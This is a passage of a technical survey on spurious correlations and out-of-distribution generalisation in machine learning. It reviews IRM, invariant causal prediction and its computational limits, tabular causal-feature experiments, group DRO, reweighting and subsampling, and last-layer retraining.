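IRM is difficult to use partly because settings such as $\lambda$ have to be chosen without seeing the test environment. On ColoredMNIST, the ERM network was 17 points more accurate than the IRM network in the training environments, so choosing between them by that measure would select the ERM network, which failed the test. Choosing by accuracy in the test environment avoids this mistake but uses information that people don't have when they deploy a model. Chen and colleagues proposed a selection rule that weighs the ordinary loss against the penalty, and it improved the selected models'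 accuracy by up to 10% on three DomainBed datasets. A poor score for IRM can therefore reflect the choice of settings as well as the objective.

Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, blame the failure of these methods on the small number of training environments. The theory behind the methods usually assumes many varied environments or some knowledge of the new one. With only a few, nobody can verify that a feature is stable everywhere, and pushing the model towards similar representations may discard information it will need later. They note that averaging several models, or several stages of one training run, improves on ERM by a wide margin, and they attribute this to the averages preserving more of the useful information.

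### Whether the benchmarks penalise shortcuts

Removing shortcuts can improve test accuracy only if relying on them causes errors in the test environment. According to *Spawrious* (2023), the DomainBed datasets other than ColoredMNIST don't focus on spurious correlations. *OoD-Bench* (2022) distinguishes *diversity shift*, where the test data contain new kinds of input, from *correlation shift*, where the relation between a feature and the label changes. PACS is an example of diversity shift, because a sketch is a new style of image and doesn't necessarily reverse any correlation the model learned from photographs. IRM's poor result on sketches therefore isn't good evidence about how well it removes shortcuts.

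Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, turned this objection into a test. On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on new data, a pattern known as *accuracy on the line*. If relying on a shortcut seriously harmed accuracy in the new environment, this pattern should not hold. On ColoredMNIST, for example, relying on colour instead of shape raises training accuracy and lowers test accuracy.

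Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a change of environment to reveal reliance on a shortcut, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still show accuracy on the line, so ERM outperforming other methods on them is weak evidence about reliance on shortcuts. They recommend looking for datasets in which a real event, such as a pandemic, changed the correlation.

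Accuracy on the line might also occur because harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue against this explanation in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They searched the test sets of widely used benchmarks for groups of examples on which the pattern breaks down, and found some whose examples shared a recognisable theme. This shows that a good average can conceal harmful shortcuts, but not how often shortcuts do harm, because the researchers were looking for exceptions.

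The same thing can happen with averages over environments. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) reports that standard methods did well on ColoredMNIST when colour correlated with the label in the usual direction in the test environment, and poorly when the correlation was reversed. Averaging the accuracies combines two easy tests with the one where relying on colour lowers accuracy.

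These methods might still perform poorly on better benchmarks, though. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial shortcuts to medical data and reversed them in the test environment. Domain generalisation methods beat ERM by a significant amount only when the shortcut was so strong that ERM relied on it completely. Even then, they did much worse than a model trained on data without the shortcut.

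Classifiers that use a language model's internal features to detect malicious prompts present similar difficulties. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested seven remedies, including reweighting the data and removing information about which dataset a prompt came from, but not IRM. The best one improved accuracy on unseen datasets by 0.7 percentage points, while the gap it was meant to close was about 8 points.

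## Selecting causal features: guarantees and field results

IRM learns its own features, which suits images, where a single pixel has no fixed meaning. In patient records or survey answers, each column already has a meaning, so people can choose which columns a model receives. Causal feature selection keeps only the variables that they judge, or find by testing, to be causes of the label. They make this choice before training, so the model can't use the excluded columns, whether it is trained with SGD, Adam or a method without gradients.

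### Parents, children and the Markov blanket

A *causal graph* has an arrow from each variable to every variable that it directly affects. In the linear example, $X_1$ is a *parent* of the label $Y$, and $X_2$ is a *child*. Suppose that another variable, $X_3$, also affects $X_2$:

$$X_1 \longrightarrow Y \longrightarrow X_2 \longleftarrow X_3.$$

The *Markov blanket* of $Y$ consists of its parents, its children and the children's other parents, which here means all three variables. Once a model has the whole blanket, no other variable in the graph adds information about $Y$. $X_3$ is in the blanket because it explains part of the variation in $X_2$ that doesn't come from $Y$, although $X_3$ alone doesn't help predict $Y$.

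For example, let $X_1$ and the noise in $Y$ both have variance 1. Let $X_2 = Y + X_3 + N$, where $X_3$ has variance 0.75 and the noise $N$ has variance 0.25. The best prediction from $X_1$ alone has a mean squared error of 1. Adding $X_2$ cuts the error to 0.5, and adding $X_3$ as well cuts it to 0.2, with the predictor

$$\hat Y = 0.2\,X_1 + 0.8\,(X_2 - X_3).$$

The child $X_2$ helps predict $Y$ because it is affected by everything that determines $Y$, including the noise that $X_1$ doesn't reveal. But this depends on how $X_2$ is produced. If that process changed so that $X_2 = -Y + X_3 + N$, the error of the predictor that uses $X_2$ would rise from 0.2 to about 6, while the error of the predictor that uses only $X_1$ would stay at 1. Parents are expected to be stable features because of the assumption that changing $X_1$, or how $X_2$ is produced, doesn't change the rule that produces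 $Y$ from $X_1$. This assumption is known as modularity or autonomy.

### Invariant causal prediction

People often don't know the causal graph. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, proposed a way to find parents from data collected in several environments. Their method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), looks for subsets of features given which the label has the same conditional distribution in every environment. A fast version for linear models has two steps:

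1. For every subset of the features, including the empty one, fit a single regression to the pooled data. Reject the subset if the mean or the variance of the prediction errors differs significantly between environments.
2. Return the features that belong to every accepted subset.

To see how this works, take the chain $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$ without $X_3$. In the first environment, $X_1$ and the noise in $Y$ and $X_2$ all have variance 1. In the second, the variance of $X_1$, the noise in $X_2$, or both rise to 4. With unlimited data, the tests give these results:

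| Subset | Only $X_1$ changes | Only the noise in $X_2$ changes | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No features | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected |
| $X_1$ | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| $X_2$ | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| ICP returns | $X_1$ | Nothing | $X_1$ |
| Accepted subset with the lowest error | $X_1$ and $X_2$ | $X_1$ | $X_1$ |

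When only $X_1$ changes, the child $X_2$ depends on $Y$ in the same way in both environments, so the subset containing both features passes the test. ICP still excludes $X_2$ because $X_1$ also passes alone. When only the noise in $X_2$ changes, $Y$ has the same distribution in both environments, so even a model with no features passes and ICP selects no features.

ICP guarantees that it will rarely return a feature that isn't a parent. If $S^*$ is the true set of parents, $\hat S$ is the set that ICP returns, and each test wrongly rejects a valid subset with probability at most $\alpha$, then

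$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The guarantee holds because the true set of causal features passes the test with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and when it passes, the intersection of all passing sets contains only causal features. An empty intersection also satisfies the guarantee, and ICP often returns one when the environments don't differ in enough ways.

The guarantee requires several assumptions:

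- The features include all the parents, and no hidden variable affects both the parents and the label. Peters and colleagues relax this in some cases.
- The environments don't differ in how the label arises from its parents, and the noise in the label has the same distribution everywhere.
- The relation is linear, although the method has nonlinear extensions.

ICP strictly requires the noise in $Y$ to be the same in every environment, though it doesn't require knowing which features changed between environments, or how. In the linear example from Arjovsky and colleagues, the variance of this noise differs between environments. The regression on $X_1$ has the same coefficient in each, but its errors are larger where there is more noise, so ICP would reject every subset, including the correct one. IRM can still find the cause because it only requires the best predictor to be the same across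 environments.

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, adapted this search for prediction. They choose the accepted subset with the lowest error on held-out data, as in the last row of the table, instead of intersecting all the accepted subsets. When only $X_1$ changes, their method keeps the child and has half the error of $X_1$ alone, but its error can rise if a later environment disturbs the child. When all the environments are identical, their method keeps every feature, while ICP returns none.

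### The cost of the search

Each extra feature doubles the number of subsets to test. In an experiment by Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, a full search took 0.067 seconds with 6 features and 1.57 seconds with 10. If each subset took as long to test as it did with 10 features, a full search would take about 19 days with 30 features and over 50 years with 40. They also tried a greedy search, which adds or removes one feature at a time. It took 1.21 seconds with 30 features but may miss the best subset.

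A better algorithm probably can't avoid this much computation in general. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that even a simpler task is NP-hard. The task is to decide whether any non-empty subset of features has the same non-zero regression coefficients in two environments, when the model is linear and the covariances are known exactly. A method that always solved it in time polynomial in the number of features would also yield polynomial-time methods for a large class of problems that most researchers believe have none.

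The proof converts a logical formula into a regression problem with two environments, where an invariant subset exists exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. Gu and colleagues prove a similar result for problems where the data are sufficient to identify the right subset, so the difficulty doesn't come from ambiguous data. Accepting approximate answers doesn't help either, because no efficient method can guarantee reasonable predictions for invariant prediction unless NP-hard problems can be solved efficiently. Choosing the best small set of features is also hard in ordinary regression, but there a penalty on the absolute size of the weights gives reasonable predictions quickly.

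These results concern the hardest cases, so a search may still be fast on many real datasets. Gu and colleagues mention that variants of gradient descent perform well at this search in practice, although nobody has proved that they find the right subset.

### A guarantee against the worst new domain

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove that an invariant subset is the best choice if the new environment, or *domain*, could be as unfavourable as possible. Suppose the label depends on the features in $S^*$ in the same linear way in every training domain. Let $\mathcal P$ contain essentially all the new domains in which this relation still holds. The regression that uses only $S^*$ then minimises the worst-case error:

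$$\beta^{S^*} \in \arg\min_{\beta}\ \sup_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb{E}_P\big[(Y-\beta^\top X)^2\big].$$

To prove this, take any domain in $\mathcal P$ and modify it by drawing the features outside $S^*$ independently of everything else. The modified domain also belongs to $\mathcal P$. Because the features outside $S^*$ are now pure noise, no predictor can have lower error on this domain than the one that uses only $S^*$, whose error is unchanged. Any other predictor's worst-case error is therefore at least as high.

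The theorem gives no reason to drop the other features when the shift is mild. In the chain with all variances equal to 1, the best predictor is $\tfrac12X_1+\tfrac12X_2$, with an error of 0.5. Suppose that in a new domain $X_2 = \gamma Y + N$, where $\gamma$ was 1 in training. The error becomes

$$\tfrac12 - \tfrac12(\gamma-1) + \tfrac12(\gamma-1)^2,$$

while the error with $X_1$ alone stays at 1. Using both features is better for any $\gamma$ between about 0.38 and 2.62. If $\gamma$ varies randomly around 1 from one domain to the next, with variance $\Sigma^2$, the average error is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\Sigma^2$. The child then helps on average unless the standard deviation of $\gamma$ is more than 1, which is as large as its mean.

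Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove a similar result for models trained on several domains. If $\gamma$ averages zero, using the child variable never lowers the average error. Otherwise, the invariant predictor has lower average error once the domains differ enough. The theorem also requires the invariance to hold in the new domain, which training data cannot confirm.

Gu and colleagues propose a compromise between using every feature and keeping only the invariant ones. They minimise

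$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal E|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal E}\mathbb{E}\big[(Y^e-\beta^\top X^e)^2\big] + \lambda\sum_j w_j|\beta_j|,$$

where $\mathcal E$ is the set of training environments, and $w_j$ is larger when including feature $j$ makes the predictions vary more between environments. Suppose the noise in $X_2$ differs between environments but has an average variance of 1, and let $w$ be 0 for $X_1$ and 1 for $X_2$. The weight on $X_2$ is then $\tfrac12-\lambda/4$, which reaches exactly zero at $\lambda=2$, unlike the weight that IRMv1 leaves on the shortcut. Gu and colleagues prove that their method can find the causal solution efficiently under extra assumptions about the structure of the data, and they report supporting results on real data. Someone still has to choose $\lambda$, which amounts to guessing how much the next domain will differ.

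### Sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested whether causal features help in practice. They used 16 classification tasks on tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset divides naturally into domains, and they held out at least one domain for testing.

They sorted the features using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner. A feature counted as *causal* only if it almost certainly affects the label and it is hard to argue that the label affects the feature. The broader *arguably causal* set added features that plausibly affect the label, even if the label may also affect them. On some tasks they also identified *anti-causal* features, which are effects of the label.

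In the diabetes task, for example, the causal features are education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Weight, diet and exercise are only arguably causal because a diagnosis may change people's habits. The anti-causal features include high blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease and stroke. The table shows the number of features in six of the tasks.

| Task | Held-out domain | All | Arguably causal | Causal |
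|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or low income | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | People without a high school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting in a US presidential election | The South | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| High blood pressure | Overweight and obese people | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Death in hospital | Patients insured by Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
| Correct answers in an online tutor | Other schools | 15 | 13 | 9 |

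For each set of features, they trained boosted decision trees, several kinds of neural network and methods designed for robustness. They tried 50 settings for each method and selected models by their accuracy in the training domains. The main results come from about 42,000 trained models.

On all 16 tasks, models that could use every feature had the best accuracy in both the training and held-out domains, within the margin of error. Models using the arguably causal features also did better on every task than models using the smaller causal set. On seven tasks, models restricted to the causal features did little more than predict the most common label.

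Causal features didn't make accuracy more stable either. On seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less from the training domains to the new one when models used all the features. Accuracy fell less with the causal features only on the task of predicting death in hospital, where the model always predicted the most common outcome and so made no use of those features.

The anti-causal features are the most direct test of the worry about children of the label. On their own, they predicted no better than a constant in the training domains, and they did extremely badly in the new domain on two of the five tasks that had them. But adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain on all five tasks.

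Nastl and Hardt also tested IRM and four other causally motivated training methods on the eight tasks with enough training domains. None improved on standard models trained with the arguably causal features.

Algorithms that try to discover the causes did no better. ICP ran on six tasks. It rejected every subset of features on four of them and found no causes of voting. For unemployment, it returned whether the person had worked in the past week, which Nastl and Hardt regard as an effect of unemployment, and the person's relationship to the head of the household, which they don't regard as a cause. Large samples may explain many of the rejections, because they make even tiny differences between domains detectable. The sample for the income task contained about 121,000 people.

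Two other algorithms, PC and FCI, infer a causal graph by testing which variables are independent of each other once others are known. PC found parents of the label on only four of 14 tasks, and FCI on only one. Both identified high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes, while Nastl and Hardt treat it as an effect.

### Missing causes, misclassified features and mild shifts

One objection to these tests is that the datasets leave out important causes. The diabetes data, for instance, include neither age nor family history. If a direct cause of the label is missing, its influence becomes part of the noise, which may then differ between domains. Other features can partly stand in for the missing cause. When Nastl and Hardt removed the year or the state of residence from the features used to predict public health coverage, accuracy in the new domain fell. They suggest that both features reflect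 economic conditions.

Missing causes therefore limit what we can conclude about the theory from the results, as Nastl and Hardt acknowledge. They accept the theorems and dispute only whether such datasets meet the assumptions. The objection that causes are missing doesn't help someone who has to build a model from the available columns, because they can't select a cause that nobody recorded.

Nastl and Hardt may also have misclassified some features. To check, they removed each causal feature in turn, and separately added single features to the arguably causal set. They also tried 500 random subsets on each of 14 tasks, leaving out the two with 7,491 features. None of these subsets did significantly better than the full set in the new domain, except on the online tutoring task. The random search is more thorough for tasks with fewer features. A task about lead exposure in children has seven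 features and so only 128 subsets, and 500 random draws should cover nearly all of them. The income task has about eight million subsets, so the search could easily have missed a good one.

The exception, the tutoring task, doesn't favour causal selection. Accuracy in new schools improved when the model wasn't given the skill each question tested, such as rounding. That skill clearly affects whether a student answers correctly, but the mix of skills differed greatly between schools. The model may have learned little about skills that were rare in the training schools, though Nastl and Hardt don't explain the result. So a causal feature can make a model less accurate in a new domain.

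The shifts may also have been too mild to make the non-causal features misleading, a similar objection to the one raised against many domain generalisation benchmarks. Nastl and Hardt support this explanation with simulations in which they generated data from a known causal graph and shifted different variables by increasing amounts. Using all the features worked best unless the shift was strong and affected only the anti-causal features, in which case causal features did better.

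Nastl and Hardt suggest a reason why using all features works so well on tabular data. If the domains contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, the best predictor in one domain is also the best in the others. This is guaranteed only if the proportions depend on the features alone. ColoredMNIST's environments also contain the same combinations of shape, colour and label in different proportions, but the best predictor changes because the relation between colour and label changes. Nastl and Hardt's explanation therefore applies to case B but not to case A.

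Causal effects can also differ from place to place. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller classes, which may have improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but had much less effect in California. Modularity doesn't rule this out, because it only means that a causal relation stays the same when other parts of the graph change.

Together, the tests are good evidence against dropping non-causal features by default when the new domain is another region or another group of people. They provide less evidence about cases where someone deliberately changes a non-causal feature or the process that produces it.

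### Cases where causal selection helped

The clearest success comes from such a situation. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues used data on the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, which included 160 samples from ordinary yeast and 1,479 from yeast with one known gene deleted. They predicted one gene's activity from the activity of the others. For each target gene, they used a standard method to choose ten promising predictors, then searched for an invariant subset of those ten. They tested the result on a held-out sample in which one of the ten predictor genes had been deleted.

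In 39 problems, the deleted gene was a cause of the target. It remained a good predictor after the deletion, so ordinary regression on the pooled data worked well. In another 269 problems, the deleted gene was strongly correlated with the target but didn't cause it, and ordinary regression did poorly. Predicting the target's average activity worked comparatively well in these cases. The invariant subset gave reasonable predictions in both groups and made fewer severe errors than ordinary regression in the non-causal group. It also performed about as well as a regression that dropped the deleted gene whenever that gene wasn't a cause.

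This is a fair test of the worst-case theory because the shift acts directly on a predictor. But deleting a gene is an extreme intervention, each test uses a single sample, and the researchers chose strongly correlated genes for the non-causal group to make the test harder. The results therefore don't show how often causal selection would help under ordinary conditions. On a dataset of schools, where the domains probably differed less, the same researchers found that their method did no better or worse than pooling.

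Nastl and Hardt point to two medical problems where causal methods might help. One is predicting pneumonia deaths, where hospital data made asthma look protective. Causal reasoning explains why relying on this pattern is dangerous, but selecting causal features wouldn't remove the danger. Asthma does affect survival in those records, partly because it leads to intensive care, so a rule that keeps all causes would keep asthma.

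The other problem is predicting deaths in hospital after the hospital changes its computer system. Nestor and colleagues trained models on records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. Performance dropped sharply when the hospital changed its system in 2008, because the new system recorded measurements differently. The drop was much smaller when experts had grouped different records of the same bodily quantity into one feature. Nastl and Hardt regard this as possible support for causal modelling if the groups reflect causal relationships. However, the grouping made the measurements consistent without removing any non-causal ones, so the result is weak evidence for causal feature selection.

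## Rebalancing the data and retraining the last layer

Rebalancing changes how much each training example counts. It keeps every input, whereas causal feature selection removes some. The optimiser also stays the same, so rebalancing tests whether the mix of examples causes the learned bias.

Rebalancing removes the bias completely in the two-number bird task. If all four combinations of bird and background count equally, background agrees with the label 50% of the time instead of 95%, and the model's weight on background stays at zero throughout training. Rebalancing also works in case A. If every combination of label and colour in ColoredMNIST counts equally, colour gives no information about the label, so the best predictor uses shape alone.

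Large networks are harder to correct this way, because they can memorise the exceptions.

### Minimising the loss on the worst group

Group DRO, the method that Sagawa and colleagues compared with ERM in 2019, doesn't fix the weights of the groups in advance. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the average training loss on group $g$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\,\max_g\,L_g(\theta).$$

The algorithm gives each group a weight $q_g$, and these weights add up to 1. At each step it draws an example with loss $\ell$ from some group $g$ and makes two updates:

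$$q_g \leftarrow q_g\,e^{\eta_q \ell}\ \text{ (then rescale all the weights)}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,q_g\nabla\ell.$$

Groups with high losses gain weight. The second update is ordinary SGD with a step scaled by $q_g$. For example, if one of four groups has a loss of 2, the others each have a loss of 0.1, and $\eta_q$ is 0.1, ten updates per group raise the high-loss group's weight from 25% to 69%.

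Group DRO has little effect when the network fits every training example with high confidence, because all the losses are then close to zero and the group weights barely change. This happened on CelebA when training didn't include a strong penalty on large weights.

On Waterbirds, a strong penalty lowered the worst-group accuracy of ERM from 60.0% to 21.3% and raised that of group DRO from 76.9% to 84.6%. Early stopping had a similar effect, giving 6.7% for ERM and 86.0% for group DRO. A network that can't fit all its training data must make errors on some of it, and under ERM those errors fall on the rare groups. Group DRO's 76.9% without the strong penalty is an exception to the explanation above, since that network also fitted its training data perfectly and still did 17 points better than ERM.

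Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the size of the group. With $C=2$, the training loss on the 56 waterbirds on land must be about 0.23 lower than the largest group's for their adjusted losses to be equal. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

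### Why subsampling can work where reweighting fails

A simpler approach is to fix the weights in advance, in inverse proportion to group size. Another is *subsampling*, which discards examples at random until every group matches the smallest in size. Both make the groups count equally, but *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found that they have very different effects on large networks.

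"An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations" trained networks of increasing width on CelebA, giving examples from smaller groups more weight in the loss. The narrowest network couldn't fit all the training data and had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. The error rose above 60% in networks wide enough to fit everything. When the larger groups were instead cut down to the size of the smallest, wider networks had lower worst-group error. A large network trained on the remaining 3.4% of the images had a worst-group error of 15.1% and about the same average error as the narrow network.

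The max-margin theory suggests why reweighting loses its effect. At a large margin $m$, the cross-entropy loss is about $e^{-m}$, and multiplying it by a weight $c$ gives

$$c\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\log c)}.$$

A weight of $c$ has the same effect as subtracting $\log c$ from the margin. In Waterbirds, each image in the smallest group would get about 62 times the weight of one in the largest, a shift of 4.1. The margins of a linear model on separable data keep growing during training, so a fixed shift eventually stops mattering, and reweighted and ordinary training approach the same max-margin solution. But they converge very slowly, so this alone doesn't prove that reweighting fails in a training run of normal length.

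Subsampling changes the max-margin solution itself. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues analyse a linear model with one shortcut, one noisy stable feature and many noise inputs that it can use to memorise examples. A model that uses the shortcut has to memorise the $n_{\min}$ examples in the minority groups, where the shortcut is wrong. A model that uses the stable feature has to memorise a fixed share of all $n$ examples, because the feature is noisy everywhere. The squared norms of the weights satisfy

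$$\|w_{\text{shortcut}}\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\,n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \|w_{\text{stable}}\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\,n}{\sigma^2},$$

where the $\gamma$s are constants and $\sigma^2$ is the typical squared length of an example's noise. When $n$ is much larger than $n_{\min}$, the shortcut needs smaller weights and wins. Reweighting leaves both numbers as they were. Subsampling Waterbirds would reduce $n$ from 4,795 to 224 and $n_{\min}$ from 240 to 112, so $n$ would be only twice $n_{\min}$ instead of 20 times.

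Their theorem covers only extreme imbalances, with at most one minority example in 2,001. But in simulations, the same failure appeared when 10% of the examples were in the minority groups and disappeared when the groups were equal in size. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data improves the worst-group error of max-margin classifiers when the features have heavy tails, meaning extreme values are fairly common.

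### Using the first model's mistakes

Labelling the group of every training example is expensive. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) replace these labels with a guess. They train a network with ERM for a limited time and collect the training examples it misclassifies. They then train a second network on data that includes each of those examples $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times. If the first network misclassified exactly the 240 minority images in Waterbirds, $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 19$ would give them about as much total weight as the other 4,555.

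Training of the first network has to stop before it memorises the exceptions, because a network that fits the training data perfectly makes no mistakes to collect. Liu and colleagues choose the stopping point and $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ by worst-group accuracy on a small validation set, which does need group labels. Across Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, their method raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over ERM and closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO.

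That gain depends heavily on how well the ERM baseline is tuned. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared seven methods on the same four datasets. It tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on group-labelled validation data. The table gives each method's average over the four datasets, in per cent, and the points it lost under two restrictions.

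| Method | Group labels in training | Worst-group accuracy | Loss if chosen by average accuracy | Loss with weak regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 73.5 | 15.6 | 9.4 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 74.1 | 19.7 | 9.9 |
| Class reweighting | No | 76.2 | 13.1 | 6.5 |
| Class subsampling | No | 69.6 | 24.4 | 8.5 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 78.4 | 17.2 | 12.0 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 78.8 | 10.4 | 1.5 |
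| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5 | 14.9 | 10.3 |

Just Train Twice was only 0.6 points better than ERM here. Class reweighting, which only makes the two or three labels count equally, did better than both. For ERM, the choice of settings and stopping point made a difference of 15.6 points, about as much as the gain Liu and colleagues reported. Much of the seemingly fixed bias of ordinary training therefore depends on when training stops and how strongly it penalises large weights. But finding good settings requires examples with group labels.

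The last column supports the theory about reweighting. Without early stopping or strong weight decay, group reweighting lost 12 points and group subsampling lost 1.5. Subsampling was also by far the fastest, taking 5 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 39 for group DRO.

Group DRO's lead comes from MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0% and the next best method, group reweighting, scored 69.6%. Only 7% of the MultiNLI training examples contain the shortcut, but subsampling the groups to remove the correlation discards more than 95% of the data. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that group DRO does better because it can adjust the group weights more gently. Sagawa and colleagues had found that fixed weights did worse than ERM on this dataset. They showed with a small example that when the loss isn't convex, there may be no fixed weights that lead to the group DRO solution.

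### Refitting only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier usually computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers have extracted. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, asked whether the bias lies in the features or in these final weights. Their method has three steps:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the original, unbalanced data.
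2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Fit a new last layer by logistic regression on a small held-out set with equal numbers from each group.

Kirichenko and colleagues fit the last layer on each of ten random balanced subsets, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero, and average the results. The regression is convex, so any solver that reaches the minimum gives essentially the same predictions. The table compares the worst-group accuracies, in per cent, that they list for several methods.

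| Method | Where it needs group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Nowhere | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Just Train Twice | Validation, for tuning | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group subsampling | Training and validation | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | – |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
| ERM, then a new last layer | Validation, for tuning and fitting | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

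Refitting one layer raised worst-group accuracy by 9 to 41 points and roughly matched group DRO. Part of the gain comes from the group labels, which ERM didn't use. When Idrissi and colleagues used such labels to choose the settings for ERM, it scored 85.5%, 79.7%, 67.6% and 61.3% on the same datasets. Retraining the last layer still scored 7 to 9 points higher, although this comparison is rough because the results come from two papers.

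The improvement came with lower average accuracy on data that resemble the training set, which fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for regression, where using the shortcut can lower the test loss as long as the new data come from the same distribution as the training data.

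### Learned but underweighted

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the original networks, without refitting anything, on Waterbirds test images with the backgrounds replaced by plain grey. A network trained on the usual data had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images but scored 93.7% on the grey ones. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5%. So the first network had learned to recognise the birds almost as well as one trained without the shortcut, but the background could outweigh the birds in its predictions.

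The network trained on grey backgrounds had a worst-group accuracy of 75.2% on ordinary test images, hardly better than the network trained with the shortcut. It saw no misleading backgrounds in this training set, so some errors on Waterbirds may come from unfamiliar or cluttered backgrounds, or from associations learned in pretraining.

If ERM learns good features but weights them badly, methods such as group DRO may help mainly by changing the weights. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested this by refitting the last layer of networks trained in different ways. On Waterbirds, refitting raised ERM's score from 68.8% to 91.1%, while group DRO's went from 90.6% to 90%. Across six image and text datasets, none of the methods for protecting rare groups beat ERM by more than 1 or 2 points after refitting.

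In these tests, gradient descent on the ordinary objective had learned the stable feature. Most of the learned bias came from how the last layer combined the features, and retraining that layer on balanced data with the same type of loss corrected it. However, the optimiser can affect the quality of the features, since Adam still outperformed SGD after last-layer retraining in the experiment by Vasudeva and colleagues.

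Refitting the last layer only partly corrects some biases. Standard networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, tend to classify objects by texture when texture and shape conflict. One such network classified these conflicting images by shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by refitting its last layer on images with altered textures. Training the entire network on those images gave 81.4%, so the earlier layers matter here too.

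### The contribution of pretraining

Most of these networks were pretrained on other data. The image models were usually ResNet50s pretrained on ImageNet, and the text models were versions of BERT pretrained on books and Wikipedia. Pretraining helps explain how group subsampling could reach 89.1% on Waterbirds with only 224 training images. It also makes it less clear that ERM learned the stable feature from Waterbirds, because the network may already have been able to recognise birds.

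Izmailov and colleagues found that pretraining and architecture strongly affected the features, while strong regularisation had little effect on most datasets. With ConvNext, a newer pretrained image network, ERM followed by retraining the last layer reached a worst-group accuracy of 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA. On natural datasets, networks with higher ordinary test accuracy also tended to have higher worst-group accuracy after refitting. Better general training therefore seems to produce better features, although the last layer may still weight them badly.

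Pretraining can't fully explain these results. Two of the six datasets contain satellite images and chest X-rays, which look quite unlike ImageNet photographs, and ERM features still worked well on them. Kirichenko and colleagues also found similar results in small networks without pretraining.

These results date from 2019 to 2022, and ResNet50 and BERT are small by current standards. The results don't show how well the same remedies work on today's large pretrained models, whose training data are also much harder to divide into groups.

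### When the shortcut is never wrong

A perfect correlation in the training data leaves the minority groups empty. Reweighting, subsampling and group DRO then have no minority examples to use, and the first model in Just Train Twice can follow the shortcut without misclassifying any training examples. Retraining the last layer can still work, but only if balanced examples are available from another source and the network has already learned the stable feature.

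Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on image pairs like those of Shah and colleagues, in which an easy digit, the shortcut, sits above a harder image. When the shortcut predicted the label 100% of the time, worst-group accuracy was 0%. They could still recover the stable feature from the frozen network if the lower image was another digit or an item of clothing. They were much less successful with photographs of cars and trucks, where the difference in complexity was greatest. When the shortcut predicted the label 99% of the time, retraining the last layer brought accuracy close to the best possible in all three versions.

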